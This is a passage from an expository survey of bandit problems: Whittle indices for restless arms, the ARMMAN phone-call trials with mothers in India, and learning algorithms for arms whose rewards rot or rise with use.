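The index makes sense only if the arm is *indexable*, meaning that the set of states in which resting is optimal only grows as the subsidy $\lambda$ rises. Some arms are not indexable. Suppose a machine can be repaired now, which takes one round and costs 3, or left for a round, after which it needs two rounds of unavoidable repairs at a cost of 1 each. Either way, it needs nothing after that. With $\beta = 0.9$ and no subsidy, waiting is better. With a subsidy above about 1.8, repairing now is better because it loses one round's subsidy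 instead of two. The two choices are equally good at about 1.8, but that number can't serve as an index because the machine should be left alone below it and repaired above it.

Whittle knew of no simple sufficient conditions for indexability. Niño-Mora has since developed some, as well as algorithms that check an arm with $n$ states and compute its indices in about $n^3$ steps. For arms too complicated for these algorithms, *NeurWIN* (Nakhleh, Ganji and colleagues, 2021) trains a neural network on a simulator of the arm. The network's output is the index if, at every possible fee for a pull, the best policy is to pull whenever the output exceeds the fee.

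### How good the heuristic is

Even when every arm is indexable, the Whittle policy is in general only a heuristic, because the planner must pull exactly $M$ arms in every round, not just on average. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, even if the planner knows all the rules and the arms move without randomness. A fast exact method would therefore give fast solutions to every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, including all the problems in NP, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist.

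The loosened problem can still be used to judge how close a policy comes to the true optimum, because its value is at least as high. *A belief-state restless bandit model for treatment adherence* (2026) reports that, in simulations of treatment adherence, the Whittle policy's average gap to such an upper bound was at most 0.43 percent. The policy earned about 10 to 15 percent more than one based only on immediate reward.

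Whittle conjectured that the loss per arm would vanish as $M$ and $N$ grow in a fixed ratio. Weber and Gideon Weiss showed in 1990 that this is true only under a condition. With thousands of arms, chance averages out, and the share of arms in each state follows a nearly predictable path. The condition is that this path settles at the same mix from every starting point, in which case the Whittle policy's reward per arm approaches the optimum. If the path cycles instead, the loss per arm may not vanish. The condition is usually hard to check, although Weber and Weiss proved that it holds for arms with three states.

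Later policies avoid it. Hong, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Restless Bandits with Average Reward*, compute the best policy for a single arm, simulate it on every arm, and steer the real arms towards the simulated ones. The loss per arm is then of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it halves when the number of arms quadruples. This needs a simpler condition, that each real arm eventually reaches the same state as its simulated one. Wu, Zurek and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, describe two further results. The loss shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate when every arm is different, and exponentially in $N$ when the arms are identical and meet some stability conditions.

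### When the chains are unknown

If the learner doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can't simply average a restless arm's rewards, because the arm's state when the learner returns depends on how long the learner was away. Cem Tekin and Mingyan Liu's early algorithm keeps pulling an arm until the arm reaches a chosen state, then counts only the rewards up to the next visit to that state. These cycles are independent, so an upper-confidence-bound rule works on them. The algorithm's regret is of order $\log T$, but only relative to the best single arm. Ronald Ortner and colleagues obtained regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ relative to the best policy of any kind, but their algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the number of arms.

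More recent work learns the Whittle indices. *Optimistic Whittle Index Policy* (2022) keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities for each arm and computes indices from the most favourable ones. Its regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This regret is relative to the optimum of the relaxed problem, because the true optimum is generally intractable to compute.

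In *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels*, Shisher, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) let the transition probabilities drift by at most $V/T$ per episode and estimate them from only the last $w$ episodes. The error from limited data is about $1/\sqrt{w}$, and the error from old data is about $wV/T$. The two balance when $w$ is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$, again up to logarithmic factors and against the loosened problem. With 1,000 episodes and $V = 1$, the window is about 100 episodes. If $V$ is unknown, the algorithm also has to choose among guesses for it, which raises the bound.

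Wu and colleagues ask how much data a planner needs before it starts. Their planner can sample every action in every state of each arm $n$ times, as if from a simulator. It then estimates the chains and applies a good policy for known chains. For arms that all differ, the loss per arm is at most of order

$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}},$$

leaving out logarithms. The first term comes from estimation and the second from the policy. For a fixed accuracy, $n$ has to grow like $N^2$ and the total number of samples like $N^3$, which is far better than exponential growth. But no one can put a person into a chosen state and sample the response a thousand times.

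### A calling programme in India

The largest test of these methods on people took place at ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many women stop listening, and the staff can phone only a small share of them each week. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) modelled each woman as an arm and each phone call from staff as a pull. A woman was in the "engaging" state if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds that week, and in the "not engaging" state otherwise.

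No woman had enough history for the researchers to estimate her transition probabilities individually, so they sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by their behavior without calls. They then trained a model to assign new women to clusters from registration data such as age and income. The Whittle index depended only on a woman's cluster and current state, so the researchers had only 80 indices to compute.

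The study randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups. For seven weeks in 2021, staff called about 225 women a week in one group, chosen by the index, and the same number in another, chosen in order of enrolment. Staff did not call the third group. The researchers counted net drops in engagement relative to the starting week and added them up over all weeks.

| Group | Drops in engagement | Reduction against no calls |
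|---|---|---|
| No calls | 1,944 | |
| Calls in order of enrolment | 1,843 | 5.2% ($p = 0.74$) |
| Calls by Whittle index | 1,322 | 32.0% ($p = 0.044$) |

In the first week, all the index-based calls went to women who weren't engaging, and 31.2 percent of those women were engaging by week seven, compared with 13.7 percent for calls in order of enrolment. The evidence that the index beats calling in order ($p = 0.098$) is weaker than the evidence that it beats not calling.

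In *Decisions and Deployment*, Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe a second trial, which assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups. Staff made 300 calls a week to each of two groups for six weeks and none to the third. For one group, they chose whom to call with the earlier approach of predicting transition probabilities as accurately as possible and then computing indices. This group had 10 percent fewer drops than the group without calls, a much smaller reduction than in the first study, although staff called a larger share of the women. For the other group, they used a prediction model trained directly on how well the resulting calls would have worked in past data, and this group had 31 percent fewer drops. Accurate predictions are apparently not enough if the errors fall on the women near the cut-off for a call.

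ARMMAN used the system from April 2022, and it reached more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in the summer of 2025. Verma and colleagues also report follow-on work, including a restless bandit for monitoring the vital signs of mothers in Uganda. Whittle's index may not be the best rule for this programme. In a simulation on ARMMAN's data, *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) found that a policy that plans for the expected share of women in each state collected more reward than Whittle's index.

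Listening matters only if it changes what women know and do. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, tested whether it does in a trial with 34,453 women. Listening time rose by 3.6 percent after the calls among women the algorithm picked, and fell by 8.5 percent among comparable women in the control group. Interviewers then asked 23 health questions. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6 percent of the called women were still taking calcium after the birth, against 24.4 percent of the controls ($p = 0.041$). The researchers also report gains for iron tablets ($p = 0.098$) and for answers about the baby's birth weight ($p = 0.008$). The third cohort showed no significant difference.

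This is suggestive at best. None of the three results would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for asking 23 questions. Also, among the women called, the comparison includes only those who answered, while the control group includes women who might not have. People who answer the phone may differ in other ways.

### What a Markov chain assumes about a person

In the two-state model, a woman's chance of listening next week depends only on whether she listened this week and whether someone calls her. If Bina's chance of coming back without a call were 0.1, it would be the same whether she had missed one week or twenty, and a third call would be as likely to bring her back as the first.

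ARMMAN's staff didn't believe this. They discouraged repeated calls to women whose listening had not changed, and the first study added "sleeping states" that kept a woman off the list for some weeks after a call. The deployed version allowed one call per woman, ever. An index designed for repeated pulls was then really deciding when to use a single one. (An arm's own limits can also enter the index directly. Zamir and Hou (2026), in *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, define one that respects a separate constraint for each arm and prove it near-optimal for large systems.)

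The model also assumes that the probabilities stay constant for the whole programme and that women don't influence one another. Two friends who discuss the messages would violate the second assumption.

Adding memory to the state can fix the first problem. If a woman's response may depend on her last four weeks of listening and on whether she has had zero, one, two, or three or more calls, each arm has 64 states instead of 2, and 128 probabilities to estimate instead of 4. Calls are rare, so there is soon too little data to estimate them all. Even with two states, some of the 40 clusters had no record of how women responded to a call, and the researchers had to fill in values.

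The planner also has to see each arm's state. If a woman doesn't respond for a week, she may have lost interest or her husband may have had the phone, and the planner should act differently in each case. The planner can instead track the probability of each possible state, but then the arm has a continuum of states. *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability* (Liu and Jia, 2026) approximates the index for such arms by looking $t$ rounds ahead, in a model where a pull reveals the true state. The error shrinks in proportion to $\beta^t$. In one example with three arms, looking one round ahead ranked the best two in the wrong order, and looking two rounds ahead ranked them correctly. The planner still has to know how the hidden state changes. For boredom or a change of taste, it would have to infer this from the same few responses.

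## How hard is it to learn when an arm gets worse with use?

Gittins's and Whittle's indices need a model of how each arm changes, and the calling programme showed how hard it is to get such a model when the arms are people. The learner doesn't need one if use can only make an arm worse. A *rotting bandit* is a bandit problem with rested arms in which an arm's mean reward never rises with the number of times the learner has pulled it. The name comes from *Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017), whose motivating examples are advertisements that lose their effect with each showing and workers who get bored transcribing licence plates.

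### Why the greedy policy is optimal

Let $\mu_i(n)$ be the mean reward of arm $i$ on its $n$-th pull. A learner who pulls arm $i$ a total of $N_i$ times over $T$ rounds can expect

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{n=1}^{N_i}\mu_i(n).$$

This sum depends only on the pull counts, so the order of the pulls does not matter. Choosing a plan means taking $T$ numbers in total from $K$ columns, working down from the top of each column.

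Suppose that $T = 5$, that arm 1 gives rewards of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 on successive pulls, and that arm 2 always gives 5. No policy can collect more than the sum of the five largest rewards, which is 10 + 8 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 34. The greedy policy collects exactly these rewards because neither arm's reward ever increases. Pulling only arm 1 yields 30 and pulling only arm 2 yields 25, so the best policy has to switch arms.

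The greedy policy collects the $T$ largest numbers for any horizon $T$, so it can be run without knowing $T$ in advance. This requires the numbers to fall down each column. If a column has a large number below a small one, like the arm in the Gittins example that gives rewards of 0 and then 10, the greedy policy may never reach the large number.

### Learning from exact rewards

A learner who doesn't know the curves sees only the last number it took from each column, not the next one. For the case without noise, Heidari and colleagues proposed pulling every arm once, then always pulling the arm whose most recent reward was highest. In the example this collects 10, 5, 8, 6 and 4, for a total of 33. The last pull was a mistake. The learner chose arm 1 because it had just given 6, but this time it gave 4, and arm 2 would have given 5.

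The learner knows each arm's most recent reward but not its next one, so it can waste one pull per arm. Any other pulls beyond an arm's optimal number give at least as much reward as the learner misses elsewhere. With rewards between 0 and 1, its policy regret against the best policy of any kind is therefore at most the number of arms, however long the horizon.

No learner can do much better. Suppose that all but one of $K$ arms give a reward of 1 on the first pull and 0 afterwards, while the remaining arm, chosen at random, always gives 1. The first pull of each arm gives the same reward, so the learner has to pull arms a second time to find the good one. On average, $(K-1)/2$ of these second pulls give 0 before it finds that arm, or 4.5 with ten arms.

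Heidari and colleagues left random noise as an open question. If each observed reward can be off by up to $\varepsilon$, their guarantee weakens by $\varepsilon T$, which is linear in the horizon $T$. When the reward records only whether a listener finishes or skips a track, it is 0 or 1 whatever the arm's mean, so choosing arms by their last reward is close to useless.

### Stale rewards and noisy ones

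Averaging rewards reduces noise, but the older rewards come from when the arm was fresher. Suppose a listener finishes 80 percent of a genre's tracks for the first 100 plays and 50 percent after that, and the service has now played 125. The table shows four estimates of the genre's current appeal, assuming for simplicity that random variation averages out within each window. The margin, $1/\sqrt{h}$ for a window of $h$ plays, is about two standard errors.

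| Plays averaged | Average | Margin for noise | Average plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Last 25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Last 50 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| All 125 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The average over the shortest window reflects the arm's current reward but is very noisy. The average over the longest window is more precise, but it includes older, higher rewards and so tends to overestimate the current one. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule uses the longest window, shown in the bottom row.

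Levine and colleagues fixed a window length $M$ in advance. Their algorithm pulls every arm $M$ times, then always pulls the arm with the highest average over its last $M$ pulls. The opening phase adds about $KM$ to the regret, and so does the delay in detecting that an arm's reward has dropped, because an average can take up to $M$ pulls to catch up. The noise in an average of $M$ rewards is about $1/\sqrt{M}$, which adds about $T/\sqrt{M}$ over the horizon. $KM$ and $T/\sqrt{M}$ are equal when $M$ is about $(T/K)^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ up to logarithms. With ten arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the window is about 2,150 pulls and the regret about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for the ordinary benchmark, $\sqrt{KT}$.

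Even so, the fixed window is a large improvement on using the whole record. In one simulation by Levine and colleagues, one arm always pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 for its first 7,500 pulls and 0.4 afterwards. After the drop, the second arm's overall average stays above 0.5 for another 37,500 pulls, but at most 22,500 of the 30,000 rounds are left. The sliding window beat an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule and two variants that gradually forget old rewards. Levine and colleagues also show that regret can be of order $\log T$ if the learner has a finite list of possible decay curves and can tell them apart from the rewards.

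### Letting the window vary

Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are no harder than stochastic ones*, removed the gap without assuming anything about the shape of the decline. In every round, their algorithm first compares the arms on their latest reward and discards those that are worse by more than a wide margin. It then compares the remaining arms on the average of their last two rewards with a narrower margin, then their last three, and so on. When the window covers the whole record of some remaining arm, the algorithm pulls that arm. The short windows detect arms whose rewards have dropped sharply, but small differences between arms can be detected only with long windows.

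The rate improves because the learner pulls only arms that have passed the test at every window length. Suppose it has pulled some arm $h$ more times than the optimal policy would have, so that the extra pulls are the arm's last $h$. With high probability, their average reward is below the best reward now available by at most a multiple of $1/\sqrt{h}$, ignoring logarithms. The rewards the learner missed on other arms are no higher than that best reward, because those arms only decline, so the loss from the $h$ extra pulls relative to the optimal policy is at most of order $\sqrt{h}$. The extra pulls on all $K$ arms add up to at most $T$, and the bound on the total loss is largest when they are spread evenly, which gives order $K\sqrt{T/K} = \sqrt{KT}$.

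The full bound is

$$13\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{KT} + K\right)\sqrt{\log T} + 2KL,$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $L$ is a limit on the starting rewards and on the drop in any one pull. Without noise, only $2KL$ remains, which is Heidari and colleagues' result up to a constant. If the arms never decline, the bound is the ordinary one up to a logarithmic factor, and the paper leaves open whether that factor is necessary. The algorithm doesn't need to know the horizon either.

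Comparing every window in every round is slow. In a ten-arm simulation, a version that uses only windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on took 7 seconds, compared with 2,271 seconds for the original, but had 22 percent more regret.

The 2020 follow-up paper by Seznec and colleagues replaces the sequence of tests with a single number per arm. Because rewards never rise, old rewards can only make an arm look too good. Every row of the table above is therefore a valid upper limit on the genre's current appeal, apart from bad luck with the noise, and the lowest limit is the most informative. The rule computes this limit for every window, keeps the smallest for each arm, and pulls the arm whose smallest limit is highest. In the example, the smallest limit over all 125 windows is 0.70. It comes from the last 25 plays, which are exactly the plays since the drop, even though the rule isn't given the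 time of the drop.

### When arms also age

The same rule works if the arms are restless and decline with time instead of use, as news stories do. If the arms stay constant except for sudden drops that divide the horizon into $S$ stretches, the rule's regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$. If they decline gradually by a total of at most $V$, its regret is of order $(VKT^2)^{1/3}$. Both rates are the best possible up to logarithms. Gradual ageing is harder than wear because the learner cannot later collect a reward it passes up on an ageing arm, as it could on a rested arm.

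Learning is easier because the arms can only get worse. When rewards can also rise, a learner has to keep returning to bad arms in case they have improved, and the less often it returns, the longer it can miss an improvement. The learner can skip these visits when arms never improve, and the rule's regret on easy problems is then of order $\log T$. If rewards may rise, no learner can achieve that order on easy problems and also stay near the best worst-case rate.

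Seznec and colleagues tested this rule on click rates for news articles on Yahoo's front page in May 2009, using the hours from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., when clicks tend to fall. They did not force the rates to fall steadily. The rule had less regret than both the 2019 algorithm and a method built for arbitrary changes. It did about as well as a change-detection method that must be given the horizon in advance.

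The learner doesn't have to know whether its arms wear out with use (rested) or age with time (restless), but all of them have to be of the same kind. Suppose there are 100 rounds and no noise. Arm 2 is restless and gives a reward of 0.5 in each of the first 50 rounds and 0 after that. Arm 1 is rested and gives either 1 on every pull, or 1 on each of its first 50 pulls and 0 after that. If arm 1 never wears out, the best plan is to pull it every round, for a total reward of 100. If it does wear out, the best plan is to pull arm 2 for the first 50 rounds and then arm 1, for a total of 75. The greedy policy starts with arm 1 in both cases, so its total is only 50 if arm 1 wears out, even when it is given both reward curves.

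In the first 50 rounds, a learner can't tell whether arm 1 will last forever or wear out. If it pulls arm 2 $n$ times in those rounds, it loses at least $n/2$ when arm 1 lasts forever and at least $(50-n)/2$ when arm 1 wears out. The best choice is $n = 25$, which loses at least 12.5 in both cases. For a horizon of $T$, every learner loses at least about $T/8$ in at least one of the two cases, so its regret there is linear. Better statistics can't help, because the rewards are already exact and the learner would need to know the future rewards of an arm it has not yet worn out.

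Genalti and colleagues find the same obstacle when pulling one arm wears out others. If the arms fall into separate groups and every pull wears out the whole group equally, the greedy policy stays optimal, and the 2020 rule has sublinear regret without being given the groups. For every other pattern of wear between arms, there is a problem on which any learner has regret of at least $T/12$.

A medley of two songs would be an example. Playing the medley wears out both songs, and playing either song wears out the medley, but the songs don't wear out each other. Over 100 rounds, suppose each song gives a reward of 2/3 per play until it has had 50 plays, counting plays of the medley. If the medley gives a reward of 1 forever, the service should play nothing else. But if the medley also stops giving rewards after 50 plays, the service should play one song 50 times and then the other, for a total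 of about 67, because playing the medley for the first 50 rounds would leave no rewards for the rest. The service has to choose before it can find out which case it is in.

### An endless supply of fresh arms

With a fixed set of arms, wear costs the learner little extra regret partly because the comparator's arms wear out too. This changes when there are always new arms to try. In Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2022), *Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits*, each new arm has a starting mean drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and each pull lowers an arm's mean by at most $\rho$. Some untried arm always pays nearly 1, so the comparator earns 1 in every round and never runs out. The best achievable regret is then, up to logarithms, of order

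$$\max\left(\rho^{1/3}\,T,\ \sqrt{T}\right).$$

The second term is the regret without any wear. The first term is larger when $\rho$ exceeds about $T^{-3/2}$. Below that threshold, the expected reward of an arm falls by at most $1/\sqrt{T}$ even if the learner pulls it in every round, which adds at most $\sqrt{T}$ to the regret. With a million rounds, the threshold is about a billionth per pull.

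Above this threshold, the learner has to keep replacing its arms. Suppose it keeps an arm while the arm's mean reward is within about $\delta$ of 1. A good arm lasts about $\delta/\rho$ pulls, so the learner needs about $T\rho/\delta$ of them. Only a fraction $\delta$ of new arms are good enough, so it has to try about $T\rho/\delta^2$ arms, most of which add to its regret. Playing the arms it keeps adds about $\delta T$ more. These two sources of regret balance at $\delta = \rho^{1/3}$. With $\rho$ at one millionth and a million rounds, the learner keeps arms with a mean reward of at least 0.99, uses about 100 of them for 10,000 pulls each, and tries about 10,000 arms to find them. Its regret is of order 10,000 instead of 1,000.

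Kim and colleagues' algorithm pulls one arm until its upper confidence bound falls below $1-\delta$, then discards it permanently. Setting this threshold requires $\rho$. A version that doesn't require $\rho$ has regret of order $\max(\rho^{1/3}T,\ T^{3/4})$.

A limit on the largest single drop is not very informative when arms mostly hold steady and occasionally collapse. Kim, Vojnović and Yun (2024), in *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints*, instead assume either that the total decline over all pulls is at most $V$ or that there are fewer than $S$ drops. They discard an arm when the lowest of its upper limits over different windows falls below the bar, much as in the 2020 rule. For the same evenly spread starting means and rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is of order $\max(V^{1/3}T^{2/3}, \sqrt{T})$ when the total decline is limited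 and $\sqrt{ST}$ when the number of drops is limited. Both match lower bounds up to logarithmic factors. If good arms are rarer, the regret is higher.

### What this means for advertising

An advertiser with a fixed set of ads can take a simple policy from these results. It should show the strongest ad until its response rate falls to that of the next one, then use both so that they decline together, and add a third when they reach its level. It can estimate the rates from recent responses without a theory of why people tire of ads. If it can always commission new ads, it should also set a minimum response rate for keeping an ad, and this minimum should be lower the faster ads wear out.

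But in this model, an ad's wear depends only on how many times it has been shown, not on when. Fifty showings in one evening wear it out as much as fifty over a year, and an ad that returns after a six-month break is as stale as when it was withdrawn. Kim and colleagues give boredom and drug tolerance as examples of rotting, and both usually fade after a break. If they do, the order of the pulls affects the total reward, so the first step of the argument for the greedy policy fails.

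The learning rules also fail if an arm can recover. Suppose the genre in the table recovers during a break, and the listener again finishes 80 percent of its tracks. The service then plays five more, with an average reward of 0.8. The lowest upper limit, now from the last 30 plays, is only 0.73. The 25 disappointing plays from before the break still lower it, because the rule assumes that the genre's average reward can never rise.

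## Why is it harder to learn when an arm gets better with use?

In a *rising bandit*, the arms are rested and an arm's mean reward never falls as the learner pulls it more. Heidari and colleagues, who use the name "improving bandit", had in mind workers who improve with practice at a difficult task, such as tracing neurons in brain images. Acquired tastes follow the same pattern. Suppose a listener is new to opera, and their chance of finishing the $n$-th opera track is $n/100$, up to a maximum of 1. Their chance of finishing a pop track is always 60 percent.

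In a rotting bandit, an arm's past rewards set an upper limit on its future rewards, and that limit was enough for the learning rules to work. A rising arm's past rewards set only a lower limit, so the learner has to guess how much further the rewards will rise. A wrong guess can lose a fixed share of the total reward.

### One arm throughout, but which one?

If the learner knows all the curves, the best plan is to pull a single arm in every round. When an arm's rewards never fall, its average reward over the first $n$ pulls never falls as $n$ grows either. A plan that mixes arms therefore averages no more on each arm than that arm would average over the whole horizon. The plan's overall average can't exceed the highest of these full-horizon averages, which the learner gets by pulling only the arm that has it.

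Which arm is better depends on the horizon $T$. Over 100 plays, opera earns $0.01 + 0.02 + \dots + 1 = 50.5$ and pop earns 60. Over 200 plays, opera earns 150.5 and pop earns 120. Beyond 100 plays, opera's total is $T - 49.5$, which overtakes pop's $0.6T$ at the 124th play. The greedy policy never plays opera a second time, because the first play pays only 0.01 and pop pays 0.6.

When arms get better with use, a learner has to take the horizon into account, which it doesn't have to do with rotting arms. If the service plays 100 pop tracks and then finds out that there will be 100 more plays, its total is at most 120, which is 30.5 short of the best plan. If it plays opera from the start and the listener leaves after 100 plays, its total is 9.5 short of the best plan for 100 plays.

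### Why the rise has to slow down

Now suppose the learner doesn't know the reward curves. Over 300 rounds, one arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 on its first 100 pulls, then either stays at 0 or jumps to 1 for good. If it jumps, pulling it throughout earns 200, against 150 from the steady arm. A learner that pulls it 100 times loses 50 if it never jumps, while one that gives up earlier loses at least 50 if it would have jumped. The learner can't tell the two cases apart until the 101st pull, so the best it can do is choose between these strategies at random with equal probability, and its expected loss is still at least 25 in one of the cases. That is a twelfth of the horizon, and the fraction stays the same if the horizon and the waiting time grow in proportion.

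Metelli, Trovò and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Rising Bandits*, prove that if rewards can jump by up to $\gamma$ between pulls, then for any learner there is a two-armed problem on which its regret against the best policy is at least about $\gamma T/12$. This settled a question that Heidari and colleagues had left open.

Giving up before the reward jumps is the worst choice in the example. If the jump comes after 100 pulls, a learner that gives up after 50 earns 125 and one that gives up after 90 earns 105, both less than the 150 it would have earned without trying the arm. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) finds the same effect in a model of grit, where a more persistent person can end up with less if the payoff comes late enough.

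Most work on rising bandits therefore assumes diminishing returns, or *concavity*: each pull raises an arm's reward by no more than the pull before it did,

$$\mu(n+1) - \mu(n) \;\le\; \mu(n) - \mu(n-1).$$

Heidari and colleagues defend the assumption with laboratory studies in which people's learning curves have this form. The assumption rules out the sudden jump, because an arm whose reward has stopped rising can never start rising again. More importantly, the latest increase limits all later ones, so the learner can calculate an upper bound on the arm's future rewards.

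Learning doesn't require the assumption when arms improve whether or not they are played. Metelli and colleagues give the example of athletes who all train every day while the coach enters only one in each competition. When rewards change only with time, the greedy policy is optimal, and existing methods for bandits with changing rewards can learn it if the total change is limited.

### Two forecasts and an elimination rule

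Heidari and colleagues use concavity to make two forecasts of what an arm would earn if the learner pulled it in every round. Suppose the learner has pulled the arm $t$ times and has seen its exact rewards. The pessimistic forecast is the total if the reward stays at its current level for good:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{t}\mu(n) + (T-t)\,\mu(t).$$

The optimistic forecast is the total if the reward keeps rising by its latest increase with each pull until it reaches 1, the highest possible reward. The true total lies between the two forecasts.

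In each phase, the algorithm pulls every remaining arm once and updates that arm's optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. It drops an arm for good when the arm's optimistic forecast is below another arm's pessimistic one. When only one arm is left, the algorithm pulls it until the end.

Over 100 plays, the service drops opera after playing opera and pop twice each, having lost 1.17. Pop has stopped rising, so its optimistic and pessimistic forecasts are both 60, while opera's optimistic forecast is only 50.5. Over 200 plays, opera's optimistic forecast is 150.5 and pop's forecasts are both 120, so the service has to keep playing opera. Opera's pessimistic forecast passes 120 only after 74 plays of each. The service then plays opera to the end and earns 120.9, compared with 150.5 for the best plan. That is just 0.9 more than it would have earned from pop alone.

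Let $\tau$ be the number of pulls of each arm needed to rule out every arm but the best. The best arm is never ruled out, and each of the others gets at most $\tau$ pulls, each of which loses at most 1 in reward. With $K$ arms, the policy regret against the best policy of any kind is therefore at most $K\tau$. No algorithm can improve on this order in general. Suppose that the rewards of all the arms rise together to 0.5, and then one arm continues to 1 while the others stay at 0.5. A learner has to pull arms past this point one by one, and on average it tries about half of them before it finds the one that keeps rising.

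Heidari and colleagues prove that regret is sublinear for a fixed set of curves. A bounded concave curve has to flatten, so the gap between the forecasts narrows early in a long horizon. With 10,000 plays, the service drops pop after 61 plays of each arm and loses 24.4 of a possible 9,950.5 in reward.

This result is limited because it keeps the curves the same as the horizon grows. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024) prove in *Rising Rested Bandits* that if the curves are chosen after the horizon $T$, every learner has regret of at least about $T/64$ on some pair of concave arms, even without noise. For example, suppose that over 200 plays the listener's liking for opera either rises to 1 as before or stops for good at 0.5, in which case pop is better. The service has to play more than 50 opera tracks to tell the cases apart, which loses about 17 if the liking stops. If it plays fewer, it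 loses at least 30.5 when the liking keeps rising. Whatever it does, it loses at least 11 on average in one of the cases, or about 5.5 percent of the horizon. The percentage is the same if the liking rises ten times as slowly and there are ten times as many plays.

Concavity alone doesn't make the problem learnable in the worst case. Fiandri and colleagues show that the regret depends on how long two problems can give the same rewards. If they can do so for up to $T^\beta$ pulls, with $\beta$ below 1, the worst-case regret without noise is at least of order $T^\beta$.

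### Forecasting from noisy rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1, the difference between an arm's last two rewards gives almost no information about the slope. Metelli and colleagues' algorithm, R-ed-UCB, estimates the slope from a longer window of rewards. It also uses a different forecast that doesn't require the horizon. The best plan pulls one arm throughout, so in round $t$ it collects that arm's $t$-th reward. For each arm, R-ed-UCB therefore forecasts the reward the arm would give now if the learner had pulled it in every round so far.

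Without noise, the forecast for an arm with $N$ pulls is its last reward plus $t - N$ times its last increase, and the algorithm pulls the arm with the highest forecast. For opera, the forecast is always $t/100$. After two plays of each genre, the service plays pop until about round 60 and opera from then on. It loses 23.2 over 200 plays, less than the elimination rule did. With a horizon of 100 plays, it makes the same switch and loses 16.2, while the elimination rule lost 1.17 because it was given the horizon in advance.

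With noise, the algorithm takes the last $h$ rewards and the $h$ before them. The average of the recent ones estimates the current level. The difference between the two averages, divided by $h$, estimates the increase per pull. The algorithm extends that slope to round $t$ and adds a bonus for uncertainty, of about

$$\sigma\,(t-N)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{h^3}},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise. An average of $h$ rewards has an error of order $1/\sqrt{h}$, and dividing by $h$ gives a slope error of order $1/h^{3/2}$. The algorithm then multiplies that error by the number of rounds it has to look ahead. Suppose it has pulled an arm 1,000 times by round 10,000 and uses a window of 250. With 0-or-1 rewards, the typical error in the forecast can be as large as 1.6, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards.

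The forecast uses a window of recent pulls whose length is a fixed fraction of the arm's pulls so far. A larger fraction reduces the noise but includes older pulls, from when the arm was rising faster, so the forecast is too high. The resulting regret bound has a noise term of order $KT^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, and a term that is larger when the arms flatten more slowly. If the increase at the $n$-th pull shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-2}$, the noise term dominates. If it shrinks like $n^{-1.25}$, the bound is of order $T^{0.8}$, and if it shrinks like $1/n$ or more slowly, the bound is linear in $T$ and therefore uninformative.

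Fiandri and colleagues show that the exponent $2/3$ is unavoidable. Suppose two possible curves start to separate at a rate of $1/T$ per pull, so that after $n$ more pulls they differ by $n/T$. The evidence for telling them apart grows like the sum of the squared differences, which is about $n^3/T^2$. The learner therefore needs about $T^{2/3}$ pulls to distinguish the curves, or 10,000 in a million rounds, and may lose a constant amount per pull until then. For arms that wear out, the corresponding regret was of order $\sqrt{T}$.

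In Metelli and colleagues' simulation with 15 rising arms, R-ed-UCB came second to a form of Thompson sampling that uses only recent rewards and has no guarantee for this problem. R-ed-UCB is designed for the worst case, and it beat every alternative by a wide margin on a two-armed problem close to that case, where the better arm looks better only after a long run of pulls.

### Thompson sampling without diminishing returns

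In *Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2025) drop the concavity assumption. They define $\sigma_\mu$ (not the noise level above) as the number of pulls after which the best arm's average so far exceeds the average that any other arm would reach over the full horizon. For opera against pop, $\sigma_\mu$ is 124, because opera's running average passes pop's average of 0.6 after 124 pulls.

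Their algorithm pulls every arm a set number of times, at least $\sigma_\mu$, and then runs ordinary Thompson sampling on all the rewards so far. After the opening phase the best arm's average can only improve its lead, so the problem behaves like an ordinary bandit. If $\bar\sigma$ is a known upper limit on $\sigma_\mu$, the algorithm pulls each inferior arm about

$$\bar\sigma + \frac{\log T}{\Delta^2}$$

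times at most, leaving out constants. Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm's average after $\bar\sigma$ pulls and the other arm's full-horizon average. The sudden jump of the earlier example is allowed, and the learner pays for it through $\bar\sigma$. That price is necessary, since any algorithm has regret of at least $K(\bar\sigma - 2)/64$ on some problem of this kind.

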